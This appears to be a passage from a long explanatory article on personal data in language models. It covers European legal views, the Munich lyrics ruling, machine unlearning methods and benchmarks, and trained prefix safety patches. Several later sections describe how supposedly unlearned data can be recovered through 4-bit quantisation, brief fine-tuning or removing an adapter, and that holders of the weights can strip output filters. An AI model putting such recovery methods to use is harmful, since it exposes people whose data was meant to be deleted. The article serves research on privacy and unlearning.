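It also assumes that people know what ChatGPT tells others about them. But ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If one answer in 100 is false, a person who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing a false one (0.99^20). If strangers ask 10,000 times, they will get about 100 false answers.

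### Whether the weights contain personal data

Whether a filter is enough depends partly on whether the model itself stores personal data, a legal question that European regulators have answered differently. In July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, by the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI), argued that a language model stores no personal data. On that view, people would have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but could not ask for anything to be erased from the model itself.

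The authority's main argument is that individual tokens do not identify anyone. A model might split the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only which pieces tend to follow which in a given context. The authority contrasted tokens with vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular object or person.

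But splitting a name into pieces does not make it anonymous if the model can reliably put them back together. HmbBfDI rejected a comparison with encryption because no key could restore the whole training set from a model. That is true, but recovering just a few sentences about a person may be enough to harm them.

The authority also doubted that extraction attacks prove that a model stores personal data. A model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and checking for a real match requires access to that data, which developers rarely publish. The law counts only means of identification that are legal and take reasonable effort. Researchers had extracted data with 25 million queries costing $200, but the authority objected that this figure left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

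This argument works better for obscure people than for public figures. The Swiss law firm VISCHER observes that anyone can ask ChatGPT who heads a data protection authority, without needing an attack. VISCHER takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use in each application.

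In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view than Hamburg's. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

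- someone extracts the person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

A developer must also consider how other people are likely to try to obtain personal data from the model, including people who gain access without permission. A model open to the public may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use. A filter can help keep personal data out of the model's answers, but it doesn't protect data that can be extracted from the weights, because someone who holds the weights can remove the filter.

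Holmen has a claim over a false answer under either view, so the disagreement matters more once a filter has blocked the answer. In Hamburg's view, nothing then remains to be erased, but under the board's test the model may still contain personal data and fall under the law. In that case, a company that builds on another developer's model would also have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and how thoroughly it must check would depend on the risk.

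National authorities are supposed to take the board's opinion into account, so it carries more weight than Hamburg's discussion paper. But it does not require them to order retraining, and they can choose whatever measures are appropriate and proportionate. The practical questions were still open in 2025, when Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) began seeking views on them through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

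### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A copyright case has since tested the claim that models store nothing. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that containing them was an unlawful reproduction.

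In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court LG München I compared the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts and treated a close match as proof that the model had memorised the text. The court considered it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probability values, since users could retrieve them. An EU exception that allows copying for text analysis did not apply, because the copy in the model did not serve that purpose.

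A model is unlikely to reproduce a 25-word chorus by coincidence, although *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post criticising the ruling, objects that the court relied on such short fragments. Even if a model that had not been trained on the song guessed each word correctly half the time, it would get all 25 right about once in 34 million attempts (2^25). A birth date is much easier to guess, so the court's method would be less conclusive for many personal facts.

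The post also cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold about 45 gigabytes, which is far too little for a copy of its whole training set but ample for particular songs and facts. The lyrics of nine songs need only a few tens of kilobytes, and a birth date within the last century needs about 15 bits.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and held it liable for damages. A filter can stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics but leaves the stored copy in the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court acknowledged that data is hard to remove from a trained model, and suggests filters, licences or retraining later versions. Taken literally, the storage order would allow OpenAI to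 keep the model on servers outside Germany.

OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and keep no copies that anyone can call up. On 31 July 2026, the Munich chamber that issued the first ruling again found that a model contained copies, in a case against the music generator Suno. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* notes that neither ruling was final and that a British court had reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images.

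Copyright law and the GDPR use different definitions, so the Munich ruling does not bind data protection authorities. But it weakens Hamburg's argument about tokens, because a model splits song lyrics into tokens just as it splits names.

### What a provider can do at each point

A filter on the output is the quickest remedy and works on both true and false statements. A provider can narrow the filter by blocking a name only when it appears with a particular claim, such as a murder conviction. This avoids blocking other people who share the name, but the filter is more likely to miss the claim when it is worded differently. As with Grok's image restrictions, a filter in one product also doesn't cover other ways of using the model, and ChatGPT's name filter did not apply to the API.

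Search can replace a false answer with a correct one if a reliable page about the person exists. Many such pages exist for Schrems, but there may be none for a private person such as Holmen. The model may also answer without searching, or find a page that is wrong.

OpenAI could instead keep corrections in an external list, as SERAC does, and add an entry to a conversation only when someone asks about the person it concerns. With 100,000 corrections of 30 tokens each, putting the whole list in the system prompt would add 3 million tokens to every conversation, while looking up one correction would add 30. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a birth date. OpenAI may have been unable to correct the model's weights, but ChatGPT could still have given the right date.

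A developer can't leave the data out of training until it trains the next generation of models, and the existing model retains the data in the meantime. The developer must also find every copy. This approach suits true information that someone wants erased, but it does little about a murder that the model invented, because no document contained that claim.

A developer can also limit in advance how much any one person's data affects the model. The EDPB names differential privacy as one such technique. In its basic form, training must satisfy this condition for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data:

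P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

M(D) is the model trained on D, and S is any set of possible models. If ε is 0.1, including the person's data can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees very little. A smaller ε requires more random noise in training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also covers only the data counted as that person's, so it can fail to protect a fact that many others have repeated online.

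For Holmen, noyb requested a change to the weights of the existing model. OpenAI could fine-tune the model to answer that it does not know who he is, or use an unlearning method to reduce the influence of particular data. HmbBfDI considered such targeted changes a risk to the model as a whole. OpenAI would also have to check that the change had worked, and a few answers without the false story would be weak evidence. To be 95% confident that the story appears in fewer than 1 in 100 answers, it would need about 300 independent trials in which the story never appears, and it would have to repeat them after later updates.

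## Unlearning experiments with successive deletion requests

When noyb asked OpenAI to change the weights of ChatGPT's model, it was in effect asking for machine unlearning. A company that grants one such request will soon receive others, so researchers have begun to test what happens when a model has to unlearn repeatedly. Only OpenAI can change ChatGPT's weights, so these experiments use small open models, and much of the text the models unlearn is invented.

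### What counts as deleted

A model has unlearned a record if nobody could tell it apart from a model trained without that record. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares all the models that each procedure might produce:

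P(U(A(D), F) ∈ S) = P(A(D \ F) ∈ S), for every set S of possible models

A(D) is the model trained on dataset D, F is the forget set (the data to delete), D \ F is the remaining data, and U is the unlearning procedure. Differential privacy is a weaker guarantee here, because with any ε above zero the deleted record may still have a small influence on the model.

Exact unlearning fully meets the formal definition of unlearning, while approximate unlearning is only meant to make the model behave much like one that was never trained on the data.

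### Splitting the training data

Full retraining is exact but costs a whole training run. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which works like this:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into parts called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange nothing.
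3. The models vote on each answer.
4. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

With 20 shards, retraining one model costs about a twentieth of a full run. Ten requests handled one at a time therefore cost half a full run, while retraining everything after each request would cost ten. If the developer waits and handles all ten together, some will fall in the same shard, which then needs retraining only once. With S shards and K requests, the expected share of shards affected is:

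1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

For ten requests this comes to 40%, or about 8 of the 20 shards. For fifty it is 92%, or about 18.5 shards. Handling fifty requests one at a time would take as much computation as 2.5 full training runs, so waiting still saves a lot, but by then the developer might as well retrain everything. In the experiments, the savings disappeared at about three requests per shard.

SISA also saves copies of each model during training. Retraining can then restart from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the deleted record, which reduces the average computation needed for a single deletion by up to a third.

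SISA's performance depended on the task. On shopping records, it handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast, and the right category was among its five best guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data nearly removed this kind of loss, but SISA cannot delete anything the starting model had learned.

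SISA is poorly suited to large language models. The developer would have to run 20 models for every answer, and voting works for category labels but not for paragraphs, which each model would word differently. The developer could instead average the models' probabilities for each next token, but this would still require running all 20 at every token. Each model would also be trained on only 5% of the text, which the ImageNet result suggests would make it much weaker.

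A person's data is also rarely in one place. If 50 documents that mention someone are scattered at random across the 20 shards, one request from that person affects about 18.5 shards, as many as 50 requests that concern one document each. If training costs $490 million, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, retraining one shard would cost about $24.5 million.

### Training a model to forget

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. Most of them minimise a loss with two parts:

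L(θ) = L_forget(θ; F) + λ · L_retain(θ; R)

The first part of the loss penalises the model for retaining information from the forget set F. The second part penalises it for getting worse on R, a sample of text it should still handle well. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

**Gradient ascent** uses only the first part and reverses ordinary training. It lowers the probability of each token in the deleted text by minimising:

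L_GA = Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the tokens in F

This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training has no natural stopping point. Deleted text also consists mostly of ordinary words, and a model that learns to avoid them soon cannot write anything sensible.

**Gradient difference** adds the ordinary training loss L on the retained text:

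L_GD = L_GA(F) + λ · L(R)

The result then depends heavily on which retained examples R contains. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods with fewer and fewer retained examples. With about 250 examples instead of 5,000, every method significantly damaged the model's knowledge of related topics. Replacing 90% of the examples with questions on a different subject did similar harm. A developer may not know which knowledge is closely related to the deleted data, and may no longer have the right to use the original training text.

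**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the deleted text as an answer that people have rejected. It compares the model with a reference copy from before the unlearning:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x)))], averaged over the texts x in F

Here p_θ(x) and p_ref(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text, β is usually 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r is the ratio p_θ(x) / p_ref(x), NPO's updates are 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β) times as strong as those of gradient ascent. At the start, r and this factor are both 1. Once the model has halved the probability of every token in a 100-token passage, r is 2^−100 and the factor has dropped to about 0.002. The weaker updates slow the collapse but can also leave some of the knowledge in place.

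**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, introduced in 2024 mainly for dangerous knowledge, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set:

L_RMU = E_F ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + λ · E_R ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) denotes the activations at one chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. On retained text, the second term keeps the activations close to those of the original model, h_ref(x). On deleted material, the later layers receive something close to noise and cannot produce a useful answer. But RMU trains only a few layers, so knowledge held elsewhere may survive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *FIT to Forget* against other methods that change only a small part of the network.

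### How TOFU and MUSE test a deletion

To judge an approximate unlearning method, researchers need a model trained without the deleted data, but they cannot afford to train a large one from scratch. Benchmarks instead train an existing model on new data, then apply the method to remove the effect of some of that data. The result is compared with a second copy of the existing model, trained only on the rest of the new data.

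TOFU, from early 2024, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, the model's earlier training data cannot have included them. The model learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts test what else the model has lost.

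MUSE, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, published later that year, uses real text: BBC news articles in one test and the Harry Potter books in another. It sets six requirements:

- The model cannot repeat the deleted text word for word.
- It cannot answer questions about that text.
- Nobody can detect that the text was ever in the training data.
- The model keeps its other knowledge.
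- The method still works when the deletion is large.
- It still works when requests arrive one after another.

An unlearning method can fail the detection requirement by changing the model's predictions on deleted text too little or too much. A model usually predicts its training text better than other text, so an attacker can guess that a passage was in the training data if the model still predicts it unusually well. The attacker can also guess this if unlearning has made the predictions abnormally bad.

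Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for the news articles. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's output matched the original text or the right answer.

| Model | Repeats deleted text | Answers questions on deleted text | Answers questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
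| Trained without the deleted articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The model that never saw the deleted articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, since it could guess some answers or work them out from other knowledge. A good unlearning method should produce a score close to that. Gradient difference did, but the model lost half its knowledge of the retained articles. NPO with retained text almost stopped the model from repeating the deleted articles, yet the model could still answer most questions about them. A developer that checked only for copied passages would have considered that deletion a success.

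The methods at least require little compute. The slowest took 9.11 seconds per training step on eight GPUs, with about 65,500 tokens in each step. At that speed, ten passes over the 0.8 million deleted tokens would take less than 20 minutes.

### Four requests in a row

To test successive requests, Lee and colleagues enlarged the collection of news to be deleted to 3.3 million tokens and divided it into four parts. They applied each method to one part after another and measured what the model still knew about the retained articles. Gradient ascent, NPO and the versions of both that use retained text tended to lower this score significantly as requests accumulated. The researchers concluded that the methods were not ready for a service that receives deletion requests regularly.

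Each request covered 0.8 million tokens, far more than most individuals would ask a company to delete, which made the test harsher than real use. Some of the damage may have come from the total amount removed, since deleting larger collections in a single request also lowered the score. The test was lenient in using only four requests, because a real service would receive many more. It also measured only retained knowledge, not whether the first deletion still held after the fourth.

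*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) offers one explanation for NPO's decline. NPO compares the model with a reference copy from before the current round of unlearning. At the second request, that copy is the model the first request has already damaged, so the damage becomes part of the reference. Using the original model as the reference every time stabilised the results, but it requires the developer to keep a model that still contains everything people have asked the developer to delete.

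A developer could reduce the number of rounds by handling requests in batches, as with SISA, but European law normally gives a company about a month to respond. *ICCU* (2026) assumes periodic rounds of this kind and also requires that the order of the requests not matter and that a new request neither bring back deleted knowledge nor weaken the model's general ability.

### A separate detector for each request

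Gao and colleagues tried to meet such conditions by leaving the original weights alone. Their system, O3, has no connection with OpenAI's model of the same name. It adds a LoRA adapter that learns to answer questions about deleted material with "I don't know" or a random label. To stop a new request from disturbing earlier ones, the training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_CE + λ · ‖A_{t−1}ᵀ A_t‖²

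L_CE is the loss that trains the model to give the replacement answers, and A_t is one of the adapter's two matrices after request t. The penalty is zero when the columns of the new matrix are at right angles to those of the old one, so it pushes each update towards directions the previous one did not use.

O3 also trains a detector for each request, which estimates how closely a user's input resembles the deleted material. The system takes the highest estimate, w, and uses it to scale the adapter's effect. If W is an original weight matrix, AB is the adapter and h is the layer's input, the output is:

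h′ = Wh + w · ABh

An unrelated question gets a w near 0, so the original model answers it. This is how O3 protects the model's other abilities without any retained text.

The researchers tested O3 on three successive TOFU deletion requests, covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the third request. SOGD is a version of gradient difference with a more elaborate training procedure, and SOPO trains the model to refuse.

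| Method | Deleted authors | Remaining invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 16.5% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SOGD | 17.4% | 82.3% | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| SOPO | 34.5% | 80.2% | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| O3 | 15.5% | 84.9% | 88.8% | 86.1% |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference both looked tolerable after the first request, but gradient ascent collapsed at the second and gradient difference at the third. A test with a single request would have missed these failures. O3 lost less than 1 percentage point on everything it was supposed to keep, but it still correctly answered 19.7% of the questions about the deleted authors that were not used in training.

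O3 did less well when the task was to sort users' requests by purpose, such as travel or work. Its accuracy on the deleted categories was 10.3% after the first request, 50.5% after the second and 40.6% after the third. It kept its other abilities, but the later deletions were far from complete.

Training O3 takes relatively little computing because it changes 20 million parameters, compared with 6,758 million for the other methods. However, the detectors and adapter added 5.6% to the computing for each answer, and every input has to pass through every detector. Even if the 5.6% covers all three detectors in the TOFU test, 100 detectors with the same overhead each would nearly triple the computing per answer. The system also has to keep numerical summaries of the deleted material for the detectors to compare with new questions, and a regulator might ask whether those summaries are personal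 data too.

O3's original weights still contain everything that people asked the developer to delete. Gao and colleagues accept this and argue that exact removal is often unnecessary and impractical. They note that users of a closed model cannot tell which version a company is running, and suggest cryptographic proofs that each answer came from the system with the adapter. Such a proof would reassure someone who worries about ChatGPT's answers, but it would not satisfy the European Data Protection Board's test, which also covers what someone could extract from the model itself.

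### Hundreds of requests

Earlier studies usually tested fewer than ten deletion requests. Xu and colleagues tested up to 300 on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. With plain gradient ascent, a model with 8 billion parameters lost much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep within 25 requests. The researchers attribute such failures partly to similar phrases recurring in many requests. The model learns each time to avoid the same ordinary words, until it can no longer use them.

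Their method, FIT, changes the weights themselves and treats each request in three steps:

1. It compares the new text with earlier requests and drops the parts that repeat them. Since "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look almost the same, it also checks whether removing a passage changes the model's loss, and keeps the passage if it does.
2. It measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to the text. If the reaction is weak, it uses an aggressive method that trains on random labels. For a medium reaction it uses NPO, and for a strong one it uses NPO with extra protection for retained knowledge.
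3. It switches off each layer in turn to see which ones matter most for the text, then changes only those layers.

The second step is most cautious with the text that affects the model most. This protects the model, but it may leave more of the text's influence in the model in cases where the person requesting deletion has the most to lose.

On scales from 0 to 1, FIT scored up to 0.09 higher on forgetting and up to 0.08 higher on retained knowledge than O3 and ALKN, another method for successive requests. These gains are modest, and the same researchers designed the test, using personal, copyrighted and harmful text generated by GPT-4o. More importantly, the models kept their performance on general tests, including school mathematics, after hundreds of requests. This also matters for security, because an attacker could flood a service with deletion requests to damage its model.

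FIT also needs more resources over time, though its needs grow more slowly than O3's. It compares each new request with all the earlier ones, so it must keep some record of deleted text. The comparison happens only when a request arrives, so it does not slow down the model's answers.

Other researchers have concentrated on protecting earlier deletions. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) tries to remove only what the deleted text adds to the knowledge in the retained text. One of its tests removed sentences about Harry Potter characters in three steps, and the earlier deletions held while the model's general abilities stayed stable. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes a method called COP that limits how far each update can disturb earlier deletions. For a small change Δθ in the weights, an earlier deletion's loss changes by approximately:

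ΔL_old ≈ ∇L_old · Δθ

If the update is at right angles to the old gradient, their dot product is zero and the earlier deletion should hold. This approximation becomes less reliable as the changes get larger. On TOFU and a second benchmark, COP kept more of the model's other abilities than the methods it builds on, and its forgetting was no weaker.

Some recent methods do not try to remove the knowledge. ICCU gives the model rules about what to refuse, and *CURaTE* (2026) aims only to stop the model from revealing flagged information. *CURaTE* reports that its method can process new requests in real time with almost no overhead. That would suit someone like Holmen, who wants a false story to stop immediately. But like ChatGPT's name filter, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

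### Whether the data is gone

A model that no longer answers questions about a deleted text may still hold the information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can restore much of it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory, and many people use it to run models on cheaper hardware. The researchers took models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books and compressed them to 4 bits per weight. For unlearning methods that also protect the knowledge a model should keep, the models had an average of 21% of the deleted knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards.

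In one case, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books scored 13.0 on repeating them word for word. After compression it scored 75.6. The original model scored 99.8, or 85.3 when compressed in the same way, so the unlearned model reached almost 90% of the original's score once both were compressed. Compression did not raise the score of a model trained without the books, which went from 14.3 to 13.6, so the recovered text must have come from traces that unlearning had left in the weights.

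The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes each weight. Quantisation rounds a weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| ÷ 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 200. The rounded values are then 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.5, the chance that it now rounds to a different value is about 2% at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, nearly all the weights therefore round to the same values as before the unlearning. This fits the experiments, where compression to 8 bits brought back very little of the unlearned knowledge. At 4 bits, two techniques more sophisticated than simple rounding reversed the unlearning just as much.

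Developers deliberately keep unlearning changes small to avoid harming the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, limited to the parts of the network most involved with the deleted text. With this method, one NPO model's score for repeating the books after compression fell from 66.0 to 0, but its score on retained knowledge also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. Another model, unlearned with gradient difference, lost almost its entire score on a test of truthfulness. The researchers acknowledge that the method is unstable and depends heavily on its settings.

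Successive deletion requests make unlearning harder. Xu and colleagues observe that a model collapses if its weights drift too far, and that the deleted information can be recovered if the weights move too little. A developer has to keep the weights between these limits through hundreds of updates.

Brief retraining is another way to recover deleted data. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small amount of text and checks whether other deleted knowledge returns. Some of what seems to return may be new learning, so a fair test compares the result with a model that never saw the data and was trained the same way. Xu and colleagues report that FIT resists both retraining and quantisation better than the methods they compared it with. They expect adapters such as O3's to be more vulnerable, because the original weights still hold the information. Someone who has O3's weights could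 restore the original model without retraining by removing the adapter.

Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot compress or retrain the model, so these attacks mainly concern models whose weights are public or stolen. But a company may compress its own model to save money. If it tests a deletion on the full model and then serves a 4-bit version, it could restore the deleted data without noticing.

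## Safety patches as small trained prefixes

The unlearning method O3 left a model's original weights unchanged and put its corrections in an adapter. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Chen and colleagues added far less, only 50 trained vectors placed before the user's input. They wanted model vendors to fix faults between major releases by sending customers a small file, as software companies do. Each patch worked well on its own, but later patches undid much of the earlier ones' effect.

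### How a prefix changes a model

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A system prompt is made of real words, so it is limited to embeddings the model already has. The vectors in a patch can take any values, including ones that match no word. The model uses these vectors as it writes, just as it uses earlier text. Fifty vectors contain 204,800 numbers (50 × 4,096), equal to 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

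Training starts from the embeddings of a short instruction such as "Generate a safe response". On the toxicity test, the patched model avoided toxic answers on 82% of prompts with this starting point, compared with 34% when training started from random values.

Training then has two stages, and both need a safer model to learn from. In the first, the patch learns to make the original model imitate the safer model's answers by minimising this loss:

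L_1(P) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | P, x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here P is the patch, x is the request, y is the safer model's answer and θ is the original model's weights. This is the usual loss for predicting the next token, but training changes only P.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. In each pair, y_w is the preferred answer, from the safer model, and y_l is the rejected answer, from the original one. The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is:

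L_2(P) = −log σ(β · [log(p_P(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − log(p_P(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x))])

p_P is the probability that the model gives to an answer with the current patch. p_ref is the probability from a fixed copy, normally the model as it was when this stage began. The loss falls when the patch makes the preferred answer more likely, compared with that copy, or the rejected answer less likely. NPO, the unlearning method, comes from the same formula but keeps only the part about rejected answers.

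At the start of the second stage, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and σ gives 0.5. Suppose training makes each of the 50 tokens in a preferred answer 10% more likely and each of the 50 tokens in a rejected one 10% less likely. The bracket rises to about 10. With β at 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, σ gives 0.73. Updates from this pair are then about half as strong as at the start, so training concentrates on pairs that the patch still gets wrong.

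Neither stage was enough alone. After only the first, the model wrote fluently but was nearly as toxic as before, and it ranked the safer answer higher in only about half the pairs, no better than chance. A patch trained only in the second stage reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Arif and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is e raised to another model's average loss per token on the text. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

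### Choosing the training pairs

The quality of the second stage depends on how clearly the two answers differ, so the researchers set a rule for each problem:

- For toxicity, they used sentence openings that look innocent but tend to draw toxic continuations. The original and the safer model each wrote 25 continuations, and Google's Perspective tool scored them from 0 to 1. The preferred answer was the safer model's least toxic one, if it scored 0.5 or less. The rejected answer had to score more than 0.3 higher.
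- For gender bias, they averaged two measures: how often the text contained gendered words, and how strongly the model favoured "he" or "she" as the next word. The two answers had to differ by more than 0.1.
- For harmful requests, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 classifier had to judge the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe.

These rules reduce noise in the training signal by removing ambiguous pairs. But they also remove most borderline cases, such as a blunt but acceptable answer, where a model most needs guidance.

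### Results for single patches

The researchers tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for toxicity. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of several sampled answers was toxic. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Toxic rate, original | With a written safety instruction | With the patch | Safer model | Knowledge, original → patched |
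|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The written instruction barely helped, so most of the gain came from training the vectors. Two of the patched models were less toxic than the safer models they had learned from, which is possible because the second stage also pushes a model away from the toxic answers. On a different collection of prompts, the patch cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate from 84.2% to 5.8%, so its effect was not limited to one test set.

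Aya-23-8B lost some knowledge in reaching its very low toxic rate. Its MMLU score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost about a fifth of the knowledge the test can detect. Its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. The safer version of Aya scored 48.2% overall and was only slightly more toxic, so most of the overall loss was probably avoidable.

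The bias patches cut the share of Llama-2-7B's sentences with gendered words from 29% to 1%. However, one published pair of examples suggests that a patch can do this without helping the user much. The researchers asked Vicuna-7B, another open model, to continue one sentence about a friend who likes the colour grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The patched model wrote the same words both times, about a sociable friend who enjoys travelling. A stock sentence without pronouns does well on the bias test and may have low perplexity, but it does not address the prompt.

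The researchers patched three models that had complied with 68% to 70% of the 320 harmful requests in a public test set. The patched models complied with none of them.

### Costs, and the comparison with LoRA

Training the toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took 1.7 GPU-hours and 1,079 examples, while training the safer model took about 96 GPU-hours and 24,576 pairs. The patch is a 4.71 MB file, compared with 13 GB for the full model. At 100 megabits per second, a customer would download the patch in under a second and the model in about 19 minutes.

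The comparison of training times makes the patch look quicker to produce than it may be, because its examples come from the safer model. If a vendor has to train that model first, the patch's 1.7 hours add to the total training time. Arif and colleagues respond that one safe model can supply examples for many others, including models from other families. Llama-2-7B's toxic rate fell to 8.3% when they patched it with answers from the safer version of Aya-23, and to 5.0% with answers from the safer Llama-3. Both rates were lower than with answers from its own safer version. The main reasons to patch a model rather than switch customers to the safe one are that some customers run models on phones or over slow connections, and that others have built products around the old model.

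The researchers also trained LoRA adapters on the same examples in the same two stages. The toxicity figures in the table are averages of each prompt's most toxic answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unpatched model scored 0.78.

| Addition | Trained numbers | Training time | Extra computing per answer | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, width 16 | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24% | 0.21 |
| LoRA, width 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 |
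| Prefix patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 |

The wider adapter removed slightly more toxicity, but it needed about 200 times as many trained parameters. It took only 36% longer to train. Most of the reduction from 96 hours therefore came from using fewer examples, and a vendor that chose LoRA would get nearly all of that reduction too.

How much more efficiently the patch runs than LoRA also depends on how the vendor uses LoRA. The server does extra work if it computes the adapter's contribution separately for every token. The vendor can avoid the extra 24% by adding the adapter to the original weights once and storing the result, which is no larger than the original. But the customer would then have to download the full weights again, or download the adapter and add it to the weights themselves.

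*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), from the phone chip maker Qualcomm, reports a clearer advantage for prefixes. Models with prefixes were consistently safer on a standard set of harmful requests than models with LoRA adapters of the same size. This agrees with the result above for the smaller LoRA adapter, which had twelve times as many parameters as the patch but only matched it. With the same number of parameters, a prefix seems to be the better choice, but an adapter can use many more if the vendor has the resources for them.

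Alfarra and colleagues had a different safer system to imitate: a small language model with a separate guard model that replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. Running two models doubles the cost, which is too much for many phones. They trained 100 vectors to make the language model alone behave like the pair. If p is the behaviour of the pair and q that of the model with its prefix, the two can differ on any measure φ, scaled between −1 and 1, by at most:

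|E_p[φ] − E_q[φ]| ≤ 2 · D_TV(p, q)

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of answers. A distance of 0.02, for example, limits the difference in average φ to 0.04. The guarantee only compares the prefix with the guard model, so it doesn't rule out harmful answers that the guard would have let through.

The prefixes added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation, measured partly on real phones. The researchers compressed the models to 4 bits per weight before training the prefixes. This order avoids the problem with unlearning, where compressing the model afterwards brought deleted text back.

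### Adding one patch after another

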